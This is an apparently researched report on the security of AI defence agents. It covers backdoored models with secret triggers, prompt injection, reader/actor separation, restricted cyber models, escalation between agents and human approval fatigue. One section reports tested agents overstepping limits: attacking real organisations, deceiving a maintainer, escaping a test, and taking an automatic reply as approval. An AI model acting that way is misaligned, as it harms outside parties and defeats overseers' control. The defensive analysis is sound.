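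The six agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, and a fresh permission check before each action. An organisation should also verify the supplier's signature on every update and rerun its tests before installing the update. A valid signature shows who issued an update, but an attacker may have compromised the supplier's systems. And the 3,000 error-free trials described earlier are no evidence against a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret phrase, because the testers don't know the phrase. The organisation therefore has to limit the damage the agent could do if it were malicious.

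### Abuse by authorised people

People can misuse an agent that is working as designed, and they may have every permission they need to do it. A manager could ask the agent which employees write to a trade union. An official could add a newspaper to a list of malicious websites so that the agent blocks it for everyone. An analyst could use an agent that tests for security weaknesses to probe a competitor's network.

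An agent can also use its permissions on behalf of somebody who lacks them, a problem known as the confused deputy. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and clear the firewall logs. The insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

There is less evidence about insiders than about prompt injection. The agencies' scenario is hypothetical, and Canale's insiders were simulated. Those insiders, for example, used emergency access when there was no emergency or obtained a colleague's approval within seconds. These cases suggest warning signs but don't show how often real insiders abuse defence agents. It is also legally unclear how much data an agent may collect about the people it works with and about civilians whose systems it observes. Dotterrer and colleagues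 find no answer in current domestic or international regulation.

The agent should check the requester's permissions as well as its own. For sensitive requests, such as searching the contents of mail, it should require a case number and a second person's approval. It should record who asked and why in a log that neither the agent nor its operators can change. The agencies add that a person should review every request to delete logs.

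Two colleagues can still collude, and a busy one may approve requests without reading them. Measuring how long approvers take is a simple way to detect such careless approvals. None of these controls helps much if the head of the organisation, or the government that runs the agent, wants the abuse, because they can appoint the approvers. Only outsiders such as a court or regulator can then stop it. Publishing the list of blocked websites would expose censorship but would also warn attackers that defenders had found their sites. A reasonable compromise is to let an independent body inspect the whole list and to tell each blocked site's owner how to appeal.

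### Splitting the agent into a reader and an actor

Suppose one agent at head office can read all mail and revoke any certificate. An attacker impersonates the IT department in an email and claims that the depot's key was stolen. If the agent accepts the claim, it can revoke the depot's certificate straight away. If the email contains a successful prompt injection, the agent might also forward confidential mail to the attacker.

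Head office can replace this agent with two programs. One, the reader, examines mail and logs but has no credentials for changing anything and can't send messages outside. When it detects a possible attack, it fills in a form that has no space for free text. The form's four fields are an action from a short list, the account or certificate concerned, a reason code and the numbers of the supporting log records.

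The actor holds the credentials but never sees the mail. It is ordinary software without a language model, so nobody can manipulate it with persuasive text. It rejects a form with an unknown action or target. It looks up the cited log records itself, checks that they concern the right certificate, and limits how many certificates it revokes in an hour. It waits for a person's approval before acting on the depot's certificate or the issuing certificate. The agencies recommend a similar separation between roles they call "Reader" and "Actuator".

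Splitting the agent into a reader and an actor prevents an email from making the agent run a command of the attacker's choice, because the actor accepts only the commands on its list. An attacker who takes over the reader doesn't gain the credentials for revoking certificates, and one who takes over the actor doesn't gain the mail. The reader can't send out a mailbox, but it could leak a little information through its choice of requests. With 3 actions, 200 certificates and 5 reason codes, the first three fields of a form allow 3,000 combinations, which can carry less than 12 bits, or about two characters. The choice of log records can carry more, so head office should limit how many records a form may cite. To read the leaked information, the attacker would have to see the forms or observe which certificates the actor revoked.

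A false request that fits the form can still get through. If an attacker misleads the reader about the logistics manager, the reader may ask the actor to revoke the manager's certificate. Checking the cited log records helps the actor only if the attacker couldn't have created them. Anyone can cause failed logins in the manager's name, so the actor shouldn't accept those as evidence. A successful login from an unknown device is better evidence because it requires the manager's private key.

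Koutidis and colleagues similarly limit their model to six kinds of action, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. A separate program checks the details and writes the command. In a live test with 54 staged alerts, the model proposed 41 actions, including 36 correct proposals to block the attacker's address. One proposal named a target in the wrong format, which the checks would have rejected. In the other four cases, the attacker was using a valid account, and the model proposed blocking an address instead of disabling the account. Those four requests were in a valid format, so only a person could have corrected them. The test required manual approval, and none of the actions ran.

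The split also doesn't help if the reader fails to report a real attack, since the actor only responds to requests. Independent rules that send serious alerts directly to analysts address this problem. The reader still sees all the mail, so an insider who controls it can use it for surveillance. Keeping message contents closed until somebody approves access for a specific case, as recommended earlier for monitoring, reduces this risk.

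Some designers would add a second language model to approve the reader's requests. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a human as well for high-stakes ones. Two agents that use the same model and read the same email are likely to be deceived by the same cover story, so the second should base its decision on different evidence.

### Dual use and restricted models

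An agent that finds a flaw in a mail server and proves it is real has done much of the work needed to attack that server. Developers therefore must decide who may use their strongest models for security work.

In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model to just 40 large technology companies, under the name Project Glasswing. The aim was to give defenders a head start in fixing flaws, according to AFP's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model*. OpenAI opted for wider access through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February. Individuals prove their identity online and companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). In April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. Those in the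 highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Later that month OpenAI opened the programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices, according to Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (2026).

On 21 October, OpenAI argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that defenders have a limited "defender's window" to strengthen protections before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. Two weeks later, it released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, at first only to a small number of approved customers, because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands (Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). The first users include Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to developer O'Shei's (2026) blog post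 *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*.

Jaya Baloo, chief operating officer and head of security at AISLE, sets out the case for such limits in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026). Elite state attackers already have advanced skills, so the main concern is that a capable model lets many more people carry out sophisticated attacks. Restrictions won't stop the most determined attackers, but they can raise attackers' costs, slow the spread of new techniques and give defenders more time.

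Baloo nevertheless thinks that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Defenders need the same skills to judge how serious a flaw is and investigate an intrusion, and they have less time, money and staff. She compares the limits to the 1990s export controls on cryptography, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. Her company sells AI security tools, so it has an interest in wide access, but others share the concern about smaller organisations. O'Shei points out that open-source projects don't have corporate security budgets, even though large companies depend on their code. Even OpenAI said in April that it didn't think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

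The time gained may also be short, since cheap models can already find many of the same flaws. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were increasingly worried about such models.

A brief head start can be worthwhile if the first users repair software that everyone relies on. The depot would benefit from a fix to OpenSSL even without access to the model that found the flaw. OpenAI also says it has reached more than 1,000 open-source projects with free security scanning, which partly answers O'Shei's objection. But other people's repairs don't help the depot investigate a strange login on its own network. It needs a capable model for that, and small organisations are the least likely to have someone who can apply for access and manage it. Developers who restrict a model should therefore reserve places for small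 organisations and open-source maintainers, and set a date for reviewing the limits.

Vetting checks who a customer is, but it doesn't stop a vetted employee from abusing the model or a thief from using that employee's account. To detect such abuse, the developer has to see how customers use the model. So OpenAI may limit access to its most permissive models for customers who want it to keep none of their data. A defender who handles confidential messages may have to choose between using the strongest model and keeping the logs from the company that runs it.

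## Keeping defensive action from escalating a conflict

Active defence, which means engaging attackers as well as keeping them out, becomes riskier the further it reaches beyond the defender's own network. If head office's agent blocks the depot by mistake, the two can sort it out by phone. A mistake on a stranger's computer is harder to fix. The stranger may call the police or retaliate, and may be a foreign government.

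### From decoys to retaliation

Suppose a thief copies a month of release orders from head office's mail server and stores them on a computer at a dental practice abroad. The thief has hijacked that computer, and the dentist knows nothing about it.

The mildest form of active defence is to plant decoys, such as a false release order, on head office's own machines and watch who opens them. Head office can authorise this itself, along with the other responses inside its network. Its main legal concern is how much it may record about the people it watches, including its own staff.

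Blocking at the border means refusing all traffic to and from the dentist's computer. This changes only head office's equipment, so head office can still decide alone. A national agency that blocks an address for a whole country needs legal powers that an office doesn't have.

Head office can also ask a provider to act. For example, the dentist's internet company could disconnect the hijacked computer, or a hosting company could delete stolen files. In July 2026, AISI, the UK's testing institute, worked with the code-sharing platform GitHub to remove what an AI agent had left there during a test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, points out that attackers' agents depend on hosting, cloud computing, access to AI models and often payment services. Defenders can cut the agents off at any of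 these points, but the law needs to settle who may order this.

An agent can write a request to a provider in seconds, but a person should read it before it goes out. A false accusation could take an innocent practice offline, and an agent that misreads its evidence could send hundreds of them.

The legal risk rises sharply if the agent enters the dentist's computer to delete the stolen orders. In the United States, section 1030 of title 18, the main federal law on computer crime, makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation, and most countries have similar laws. The thief's break-in doesn't authorise head office to break in too. The agent might also delete patient records or destroy evidence that the police need.

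Unlike a company, the police can get permission to enter someone else's computer. The FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 provides for remote surveillance and disruption with a court's approval when ordinary investigation isn't enough, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*. But an American court order doesn't make it lawful in another country to enter a computer there. The FBI also plans to use AI agents, subject to human review and legal controls.

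Retaliation goes further, because the defender tries to damage the attacker's own systems. A company that retaliated would normally commit the same offence as one that entered the dentist's computer, and would be responsible for more harm. Governments claim a right to retaliate in some circumstances, but international law restricts them too.

### What a state may do, and to whom

A state's sovereignty includes authority over the computers on its territory. Governments disagree about whether another state breaks international law merely by entering one of those computers, or only by causing damage or interfering with decisions that belong to the first state.

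A state that another state has wronged may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, taken to make the other state stop. They must be proportionate and temporary and must not involve force, and the injured state should normally demand first that the other state stop. An agent that strikes back within a second leaves no time for that demand. A countermeasure against a state that wasn't responsible is itself unlawful. If the thief is an ordinary criminal whom no state directs, there is usually no state to take countermeasures against, and the injured state would ask the dentist's government for help.

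Before a state can use countermeasures, it has to identify who was controlling the machine that sent the traffic and link that person to a government. A log may prove that the stolen orders went to the dentist's computer without showing who was controlling it.

AI agents can also make it harder to attribute an operation to a state. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that existing legal frameworks assume that a human controls the operation and that investigators can trace the intention behind it to a state. An agent, however, may choose a target by itself or go beyond the operation it was given. The state that deployed it remains responsible, but other states may struggle to prove its responsibility. The number of agents also makes it hard to tell who is behind any one of them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million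 accounts.

### Blaming the wrong party

The simplest way to escalate a conflict is to hit back at somebody who didn't attack. The defender may misread the evidence, or the attacker may have planted it, for example by working from a rival country's internet addresses. An agent makes both problems worse if it treats its best guess as a fact, because it can act before anyone questions the guess. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that attribution is becoming more vulnerable to machine-generated false signals and to hallucinations by the AI systems that interpret them.

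The source of an attack can be easy to misjudge, as an incident in July 2026 shows. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If a government had blamed a hostile state and retaliated at once, it would have struck an uninvolved country.

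### Mistaking a probe for an attack

A defender might enter an opponent's network solely to get early warning of attacks. An opponent who finds the intruder can't tell whether the purpose is spying or sabotage, because the first steps of both look much the same. The White House's presidential memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) defines a surveillance operation as secret access to gather information, including information for use in later disruptive operations. Anyone who discovers such an operation therefore has reason to fear that disruption will follow.

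*When AI Runs the Operations*, published in Just Security by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the most dangerous form of escalation. An agent's operation might spread too far, or a nuclear-armed state might think it was aimed at the systems that control its nuclear weapons. A crisis could then begin before anyone had explained the operation's purpose, and the agents' speed would make the crisis harder to contain.

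The IAPS researchers acknowledge that decades of cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation. They attribute this partly to the people in charge, who calibrated each operation and could pause, redirect or abort it. States will still want to avoid a wider conflict, but past operations will be a weaker guide to the risk of escalation if agents carry out more operations and fail in less familiar ways.

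### When two agents respond to each other

Escalation doesn't require an attacker. Suppose head office's agent misidentifies a nightly backup as data theft and blocks the depot's server. The depot's agent detects that its connections are failing, treats this as a possible attack and starts testing head office's server to find the cause. Head office's agent classifies the tests as an attack and blocks the depot's reserve connection too.

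Let r be the average number of further actions that each action triggers. The false alarm causes one action, which causes r more, which cause r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

One false alarm therefore leads to 2 actions on average when r is 0.5, and 10 when r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the expected total has no finite limit. If r is 1.1, the fiftieth round of responses alone would contain about 117 actions on average, and agents that took one second per round would reach it in less than a minute.

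The length of these exchanges can vary widely around the average. If each action has a 0.9 probability of triggering one response and otherwise triggers none, 10% of false alarms end with the first action and about 4% lead to more than 30 actions. An organisation could watch its agent for weeks, see only short exchanges and wrongly conclude that long ones don't happen.

One side can do a lot to prevent a spiral by itself. Let a be the average number of actions by the depot's agent for each action by head office's, and b the number in the other direction. If head office's agent acts first, the expected total is

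(1 + a) / (1 − a × b)

as long as a × b is below 1. With both at 0.9, the total is again 10. If an analyst at head office stops 80% of its agent's unjustified responses, b falls to 0.18 and the total to about 2.3, even though the depot has changed nothing. If the depot's agent is much more aggressive and responds twice to every action, the total is still only about 4.7.

A cap on actions limits escalation even when r is above 1. If neither agent may take more than three actions against the same partner without approval, the exchange stops after at most six actions. People then have to find out what is going on, which they can often do with one phone call.

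Delay lowers r only if the problem clears up or someone checks it before the agent responds. Otherwise, it only slows the escalation. For example, if head office's block expires after ten minutes and the depot's agent waits fifteen before responding to a failed connection, the agent will find the connection working again and do nothing. Waiting also gives a real attack more time to do damage, so it makes more sense for responses aimed at a known partner than for those aimed at a stranger.

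The model leaves out how severe each action is. It counts a ten-minute block and the destruction of a database as one action each, although a single destructive act could do more harm than a hundred blocks. It also treats r as fixed, but in practice r may rise as each agent becomes more certain that it is under attack, or fall as the agents run out of connections to block. Other organisations may join in, and an enemy can deliberately set off the first false alarm, which at r = 0.9 leads to ten disruptive actions in total.

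The values of r here are invented. An organisation could estimate its own r by connecting its agent to a partner's in an emulated network, triggering false alarms and counting the responses. The tests should include a partner agent that reacts badly, because the organisation can't choose how others set up their agents.

### Agents that went beyond their authority

Caps and approvals work only if the agent respects them or can't bypass them. In 2026, several capable agents acted outside the limits their testers intended.

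The best documented case comes from AISI. In July it asked agents to attack a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of data, and let them use the live internet. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
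| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but this isn't a reliable rate for Mythos 5 because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one agent's continuing effort, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

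The set-up also contributed. OpenAI says that AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks, and that the instructions named several systems as off limits. But AISI hadn't told the agents what they could do on the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the set-up doesn't fully explain it. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

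AISI then tested for similar behaviour in a simulation, where no attack could reach anyone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, although the targets were outside its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

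GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Asking for approval is a safeguard only if a person answers and the agent can't proceed without a clear yes. AISI's main reservation about these results is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response.

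OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. The test, based on the Hugging Face incident, measured whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted targets. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but both sets of figures could be correct, because a model may have learned to avoid one kind of violation and still commit another. A score of 0% on one test therefore can't show that an agent will keep to its limits in general, and AISI says that spotting new kinds of failure is still an unsolved problem.

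Agents also broke into real organisations during tests. Besides the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations because a testing environment had mistakenly been left connected to the internet. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had entered the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed files that were not public, bringing the total to at least five outside organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that two independent testers had found further attempts to compromise outside systems, some successful. These reports leave out the tests in which nothing went wrong, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

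Most of these agents had been told to attack something, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. A defence agent told to keep mail flowing has less reason to look for targets, so the figures don't predict how often it would exceed its authority. Still, AISI thinks the agents acted as they did because they pursued a hard task persistently and looked for any way to complete it. If head office told an agent to get the stolen orders back, the agent would be in a similar situation, since the only copy might be on the dentist's computer.

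Head office should therefore give its agent tasks that it can finish inside the network, such as "stop any further copying", and not rely on instructions to keep it there. After the incident, AISI decided to control more precisely what its agents can reach on the internet and add monitoring that can block actions outside their scope as they happen. A defence agent needs the same controls. If it has no network route to the dentist's computer and no tools for entering it, it can't commit a crime by breaking in, even if it wrongly decides to try.

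### The American programme

The United States is moving towards more action outside defenders' own networks. In March 2026 the White House published a seven-page cyber strategy that promised to adopt AI agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption". Defense and disruption carry very different legal risks, because a defender can protect a network from inside it but usually has to act outside it to disrupt an attacker. The strategy would also offer incentives to "unleash" private companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026).

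The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. Csernatoni and Pawlak, however, consider the growing role of private companies in government-backed offensive operations a significant departure.

A presidential memorandum of 12 August turned that role into a programme. Vetted American companies, under the control of the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, may enter the systems of foreign criminal groups to collect information, or disrupt and destroy those systems. Officials from the two departments must approve every operation in writing, and may not approve one likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. The departments can require each company to put up at least $1 million, which it loses if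 it breaks its contract.

A company that finds it has gone beyond an approved operation must stop and report it. The memorandum gives three examples, all concerning Americans or systems in the United States, so only the general rule would cover the dentist's computer.

The government's control is also meant to bring the companies under section 1030's exemption for lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. How well this protects them is disputed. *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) warns participating companies not to count on immunity. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026) also finds that the programme raises novel questions for them. Even if the exemption applies, a foreign court need not accept American approval as a defence.

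In the autumn, the programme was still mostly a plan. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes it as part of an effort to deter and disrupt adversaries, but says it lacks details that its success depends on. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government was still choosing the programme's leaders and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies.

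### What the critics fear

*Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported that the memorandum drew immediate warnings about escalation and attribution. Under the memorandum, officials must assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Some states hide their links to such groups, so a lack of clear intelligence is weak evidence that there is no link. If 5% of the groups that pass this test were in fact state-run, operations against 20 of them would carry about a 64% chance of attacking at least one foreign government's unit.

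Nothing in the memorandum excludes AI agents, as an IAPS researcher points out in Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*. The approval rule was easier to interpret when people carried out the operations. One approval may cover an operation that lasts for weeks, during which an agent could take thousands of steps that no official has examined.

The IAPS researcher fears that an agent could hit the wrong target, do more damage than planned, interfere with other American operations or provoke a military response. The researcher proposes eight safeguards for AI operations under the programme, including realistic testing beforehand, certification by senior officials, real-time monitoring, logs that nobody can alter and a way to shut the agent down. The researcher would also have the programme accept fewer kinds of target when agents are involved, punish companies more severely for negligence and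 report to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits.

IAPS researchers argue in their earlier article that states have too much to gain from autonomous agents for a ban to succeed. They instead want states to promise not to use these agents against nuclear command systems, and want senior officials in the executive to authorise high-risk operations after a written risk assessment.

Csernatoni and Pawlak, who wrote in July, before the memorandum, worry more about responsibility. If contractors are among the first to use offensive agents, other countries may be unable to tell a government operation from a company's experiment. European companies could be drawn in, knowingly or not, because their infrastructure carries the traffic. Csernatoni and Pawlak want clear prohibitions on autonomous operations against hospitals and other civilian infrastructure, and political approval for high-risk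 uses.

Other governments may copy the programme. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilian resources for national defence 16 days after the memorandum. The timing is weak evidence that China was reacting to the memorandum, since governments normally take much longer than 16 days to prepare such a law. The law does show that a rival has its own legal means of bringing civilians into a conflict.

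### Does restraint invite attack?

Supporters of a more active defence reply that doing nothing is also risky, because attackers who face no consequences will keep trying. President Trump said the March strategy would disrupt adversaries and deny them "a safe haven", according to Cyber Daily. Even Csernatoni and Pawlak, who favour restraint, see value in acting early and close to the source of a threat. They think Europe's habit of absorbing attacks and responding afterwards will be hard to sustain when agents attack at machine speed.

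A simple calculation supports part of this reply. Suppose an attempted theft costs the attacker £100 and has a 5% chance of gaining £10,000. The expected gain is £500, so the attempt is worthwhile. Better defences can make it unprofitable by reducing the success rate below 1%. But if AI cuts the cost of an attempt to £1, the success rate has to fall below 0.01%, which few organisations could achieve. A response that cost the attacker £5,000 would deter the £1 attempt, even with a 5% success rate, if the attacker thought the response was about 10% likely. If defences had already reduced the success rate to 1%, a likelihood of about 2% would be enough.

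Penalising attackers can add to good defences, especially when attacks are cheap, but only if the penalties fall on the right people. A counterattack on an innocent party doesn't hurt the attacker, and one on the wrong government may start the conflict it was meant to deter. Arrests, sanctions and account seizures also penalise attackers, and they leave time to check who is responsible. Csernatoni and Pawlak prefer what they call asymmetric resilience, in which Europe invests in defence and rapid recovery so that attacks achieve less, rather than trying to match American or Chinese offensive power.

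The need for speed is also a weaker reason to act on other people's systems than it seems, because defenders can act quickly within their own. The FBI says that some attackers have gone from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. According to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*, it advises organisations to decide beforehand who can act in an emergency, cut off the attacker's access after an account takeover and require human approval for important decisions made with AI. Head office could end the thief's session and withdraw the stolen credentials in seconds, without interfering with the dentist's computer.

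## Supervising, stopping and recovering from a running agent

Even when an agent acts only inside its own network, somebody has to approve its actions, interrupt them or repair the damage, often at night and with less information about the case than the agent has.

### What a supervisor needs to see

A usable approval request covers the evidence, the alternatives, the side effects and the deadline. If the agent at head office asks the on-call analyst at 02:20 to approve only the command "revoke certificate 4471", the analyst can't tell whose certificate it is, let alone whether to revoke it.

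| Part | What the agent should show |
|---|---|
| Evidence | An unregistered device used the logistics manager's certificate at 02:14. A program exported the key on Monday. There is no ticket for a new laptop. |
| Alternatives | End the session and delete the forwarding rule, with or without revoking the certificate. |
| Side effects | The manager can't sign orders until the IT department opens at 08:00. The depot expects an order at 06:00. Nobody can undo the revocation. |
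| Deadline | 02:35. Without an answer, the agent will end the session and leave the certificate alone. |

With this information the analyst might realise that a colleague can sign the 06:00 order, which makes revocation much less harmful.

Many approval requests fall well short of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that inadequate or missing user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

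*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that requests for approval show whether an action can be undone. It also notes that agents look for another way to get the same result after a refusal. If the analyst refuses to revoke the manager's certificate, the agent may disable the manager's account instead, which stops the orders just as effectively. A refusal should therefore also rule out other actions that would have the same effect.

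An analyst may also need information beyond the action itself to judge it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues. Taking down the depot's reserve connection for an update looks routine unless the analyst knows that the agent blocked the main connection an hour earlier. The request should therefore list the agent's recent actions against the same partner.

Agents can collect much of this material. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an agent that researchers built while working inside a SOC. It gathered evidence from several systems and drafted the report, and analysts made the decision. The researchers first used it for their own cases. Experienced analysts then had the option of using it for four months.

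### Twenty hours of requests in an eight-hour shift

If an agent makes 300 requests a day and each takes 4 minutes to judge, judging them all takes 20 hours. An analyst working one 8-hour shift without a break can judge 120 properly. The analyst must skip the other 180, hand them to someone else, or rush through all 300 at 96 seconds each.

Staffing the desk around the clock provides 24 hours for 20 hours of work, but requests still have to queue. Suppose they arrive at random, on average 12.5 an hour, and the analyst can judge 15 an hour. The analyst is then busy for a share ρ = 12.5/15, or 83%, of the time, and the average wait before the analyst starts on a request is

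W = ρ / [2 × 15 × (1 − ρ)] ≈ 0.17 hours

A request waits 10 minutes on average and takes 4 minutes to review, so an answer takes about 14 minutes. In an attack the agent may make 20 requests an hour, which is 5 more than the reviewer can answer, so the backlog grows by 5 an hour. After four hours a new request waits about 80 minutes, which is far too long for many of the decisions that need a person.

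*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every request to a person can be less safe than sending only some, because each request uses up attention. Suppose that 6 of the 300 requests are harmful, and that 5 of those 6 are among the 100 whose consequences could be most serious. An analyst who reviews only those 100 and catches 80% of the harmful ones stops 4, while one who rushes through all 300 and catches 30% stops about 2. These numbers are invented, and the gain disappears if the method for picking out the serious requests is unreliable.

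*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well approval works in an experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the unrequested actions.

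Another 35 participants set rules beforehand for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They received 11 approval requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent still left most decisions to them. All groups reported a strong sense of control. Some participants joined after random assignment had ended, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk, so analysts might do better. Still, the result supports settling routine cases in advance, using the rule for when to ask a person, rather than just asking less often.

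Attackers can exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. For example, a thief might trigger a hundred harmless approval requests before the harmful one. A second analyst should therefore help review requests when they rise suddenly, and the agent should group requests that have the same cause.

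### Agreeing with the agent

Even an analyst with enough time may accept a wrong verdict because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The most direct measurement of this bias in security operations comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as phishing.

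Bono, who works for Microsoft, randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups. In the first, 56 analysts saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. Another 52 worked without the agent, and the other 59 received the emails in an order set by the agent, without knowing this. Each analyst judged 25 emails. Bono altered some verdicts so that each queue contained one attack marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious.

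| Altered verdict | Analysts who were wrong, with the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack marked harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email marked malicious | 54% | 48% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. A likely reason is that a "malicious" verdict prompts an analyst to investigate, while a "harmless" one suggests there is nothing to find. The order of the emails may also explain part of the effect, since analysts with the agent always saw the wrongly cleared attack after the suspicious emails at the front of the queue.

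Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent has cleared, and that the agent should close them. In the trial, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute when they skipped the cleared emails. But if nobody reviews those emails, all the attacks among them get through, compared with 46% when analysts review them. Reviewing them without the agent's verdict leads to more false alarms. Analysts who worked alone called 35% of the correctly cleared emails malicious, while those who saw the verdicts called 14% malicious.

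A SOC could let the agent close most of the alerts it judges harmless and have analysts review a random sample without seeing the agent's verdicts. Reviewing 20 a day would take 80 minutes. But if the agent closes 1,000 alerts a day and one is a real attack, the sample will include a missed attack only about once every 50 days. The SOC should therefore add staged attacks to the sample to measure how often its analysts and its agent miss them.

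Studies outside security have mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and strongest among people paid to do unfamiliar work quickly. Bono's participants were experts doing familiar work, so expertise doesn't remove the problem, although they too earned more for working fast.

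People in SOCs also worry about over-reliance, which received the highest risk rating in almost all of the 25 interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One SOC manager said that when the model works well, analysts "skip the review, because it's easier", and then skip it again. Several participants thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others wanted to give the models mainly to junior staff.

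### Losing the skill to check

An analyst who rarely investigates alone may lose the ability to notice when the agent is wrong, or to take over when it stops. In the same interviews, one analyst feared that a generation of staff would be unable to work without language models. This is a prediction, and the closest field evidence comes from medicine.

Doctors who look for growths in the bowel do work much like an analyst's, because they search many normal images for a rare sign of danger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI in other examinations. The share in which doctors found a potentially cancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

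The doctors may have lost skill, but the study wasn't randomised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections: the patients differed before and after, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and other measures of detection didn't fall significantly.

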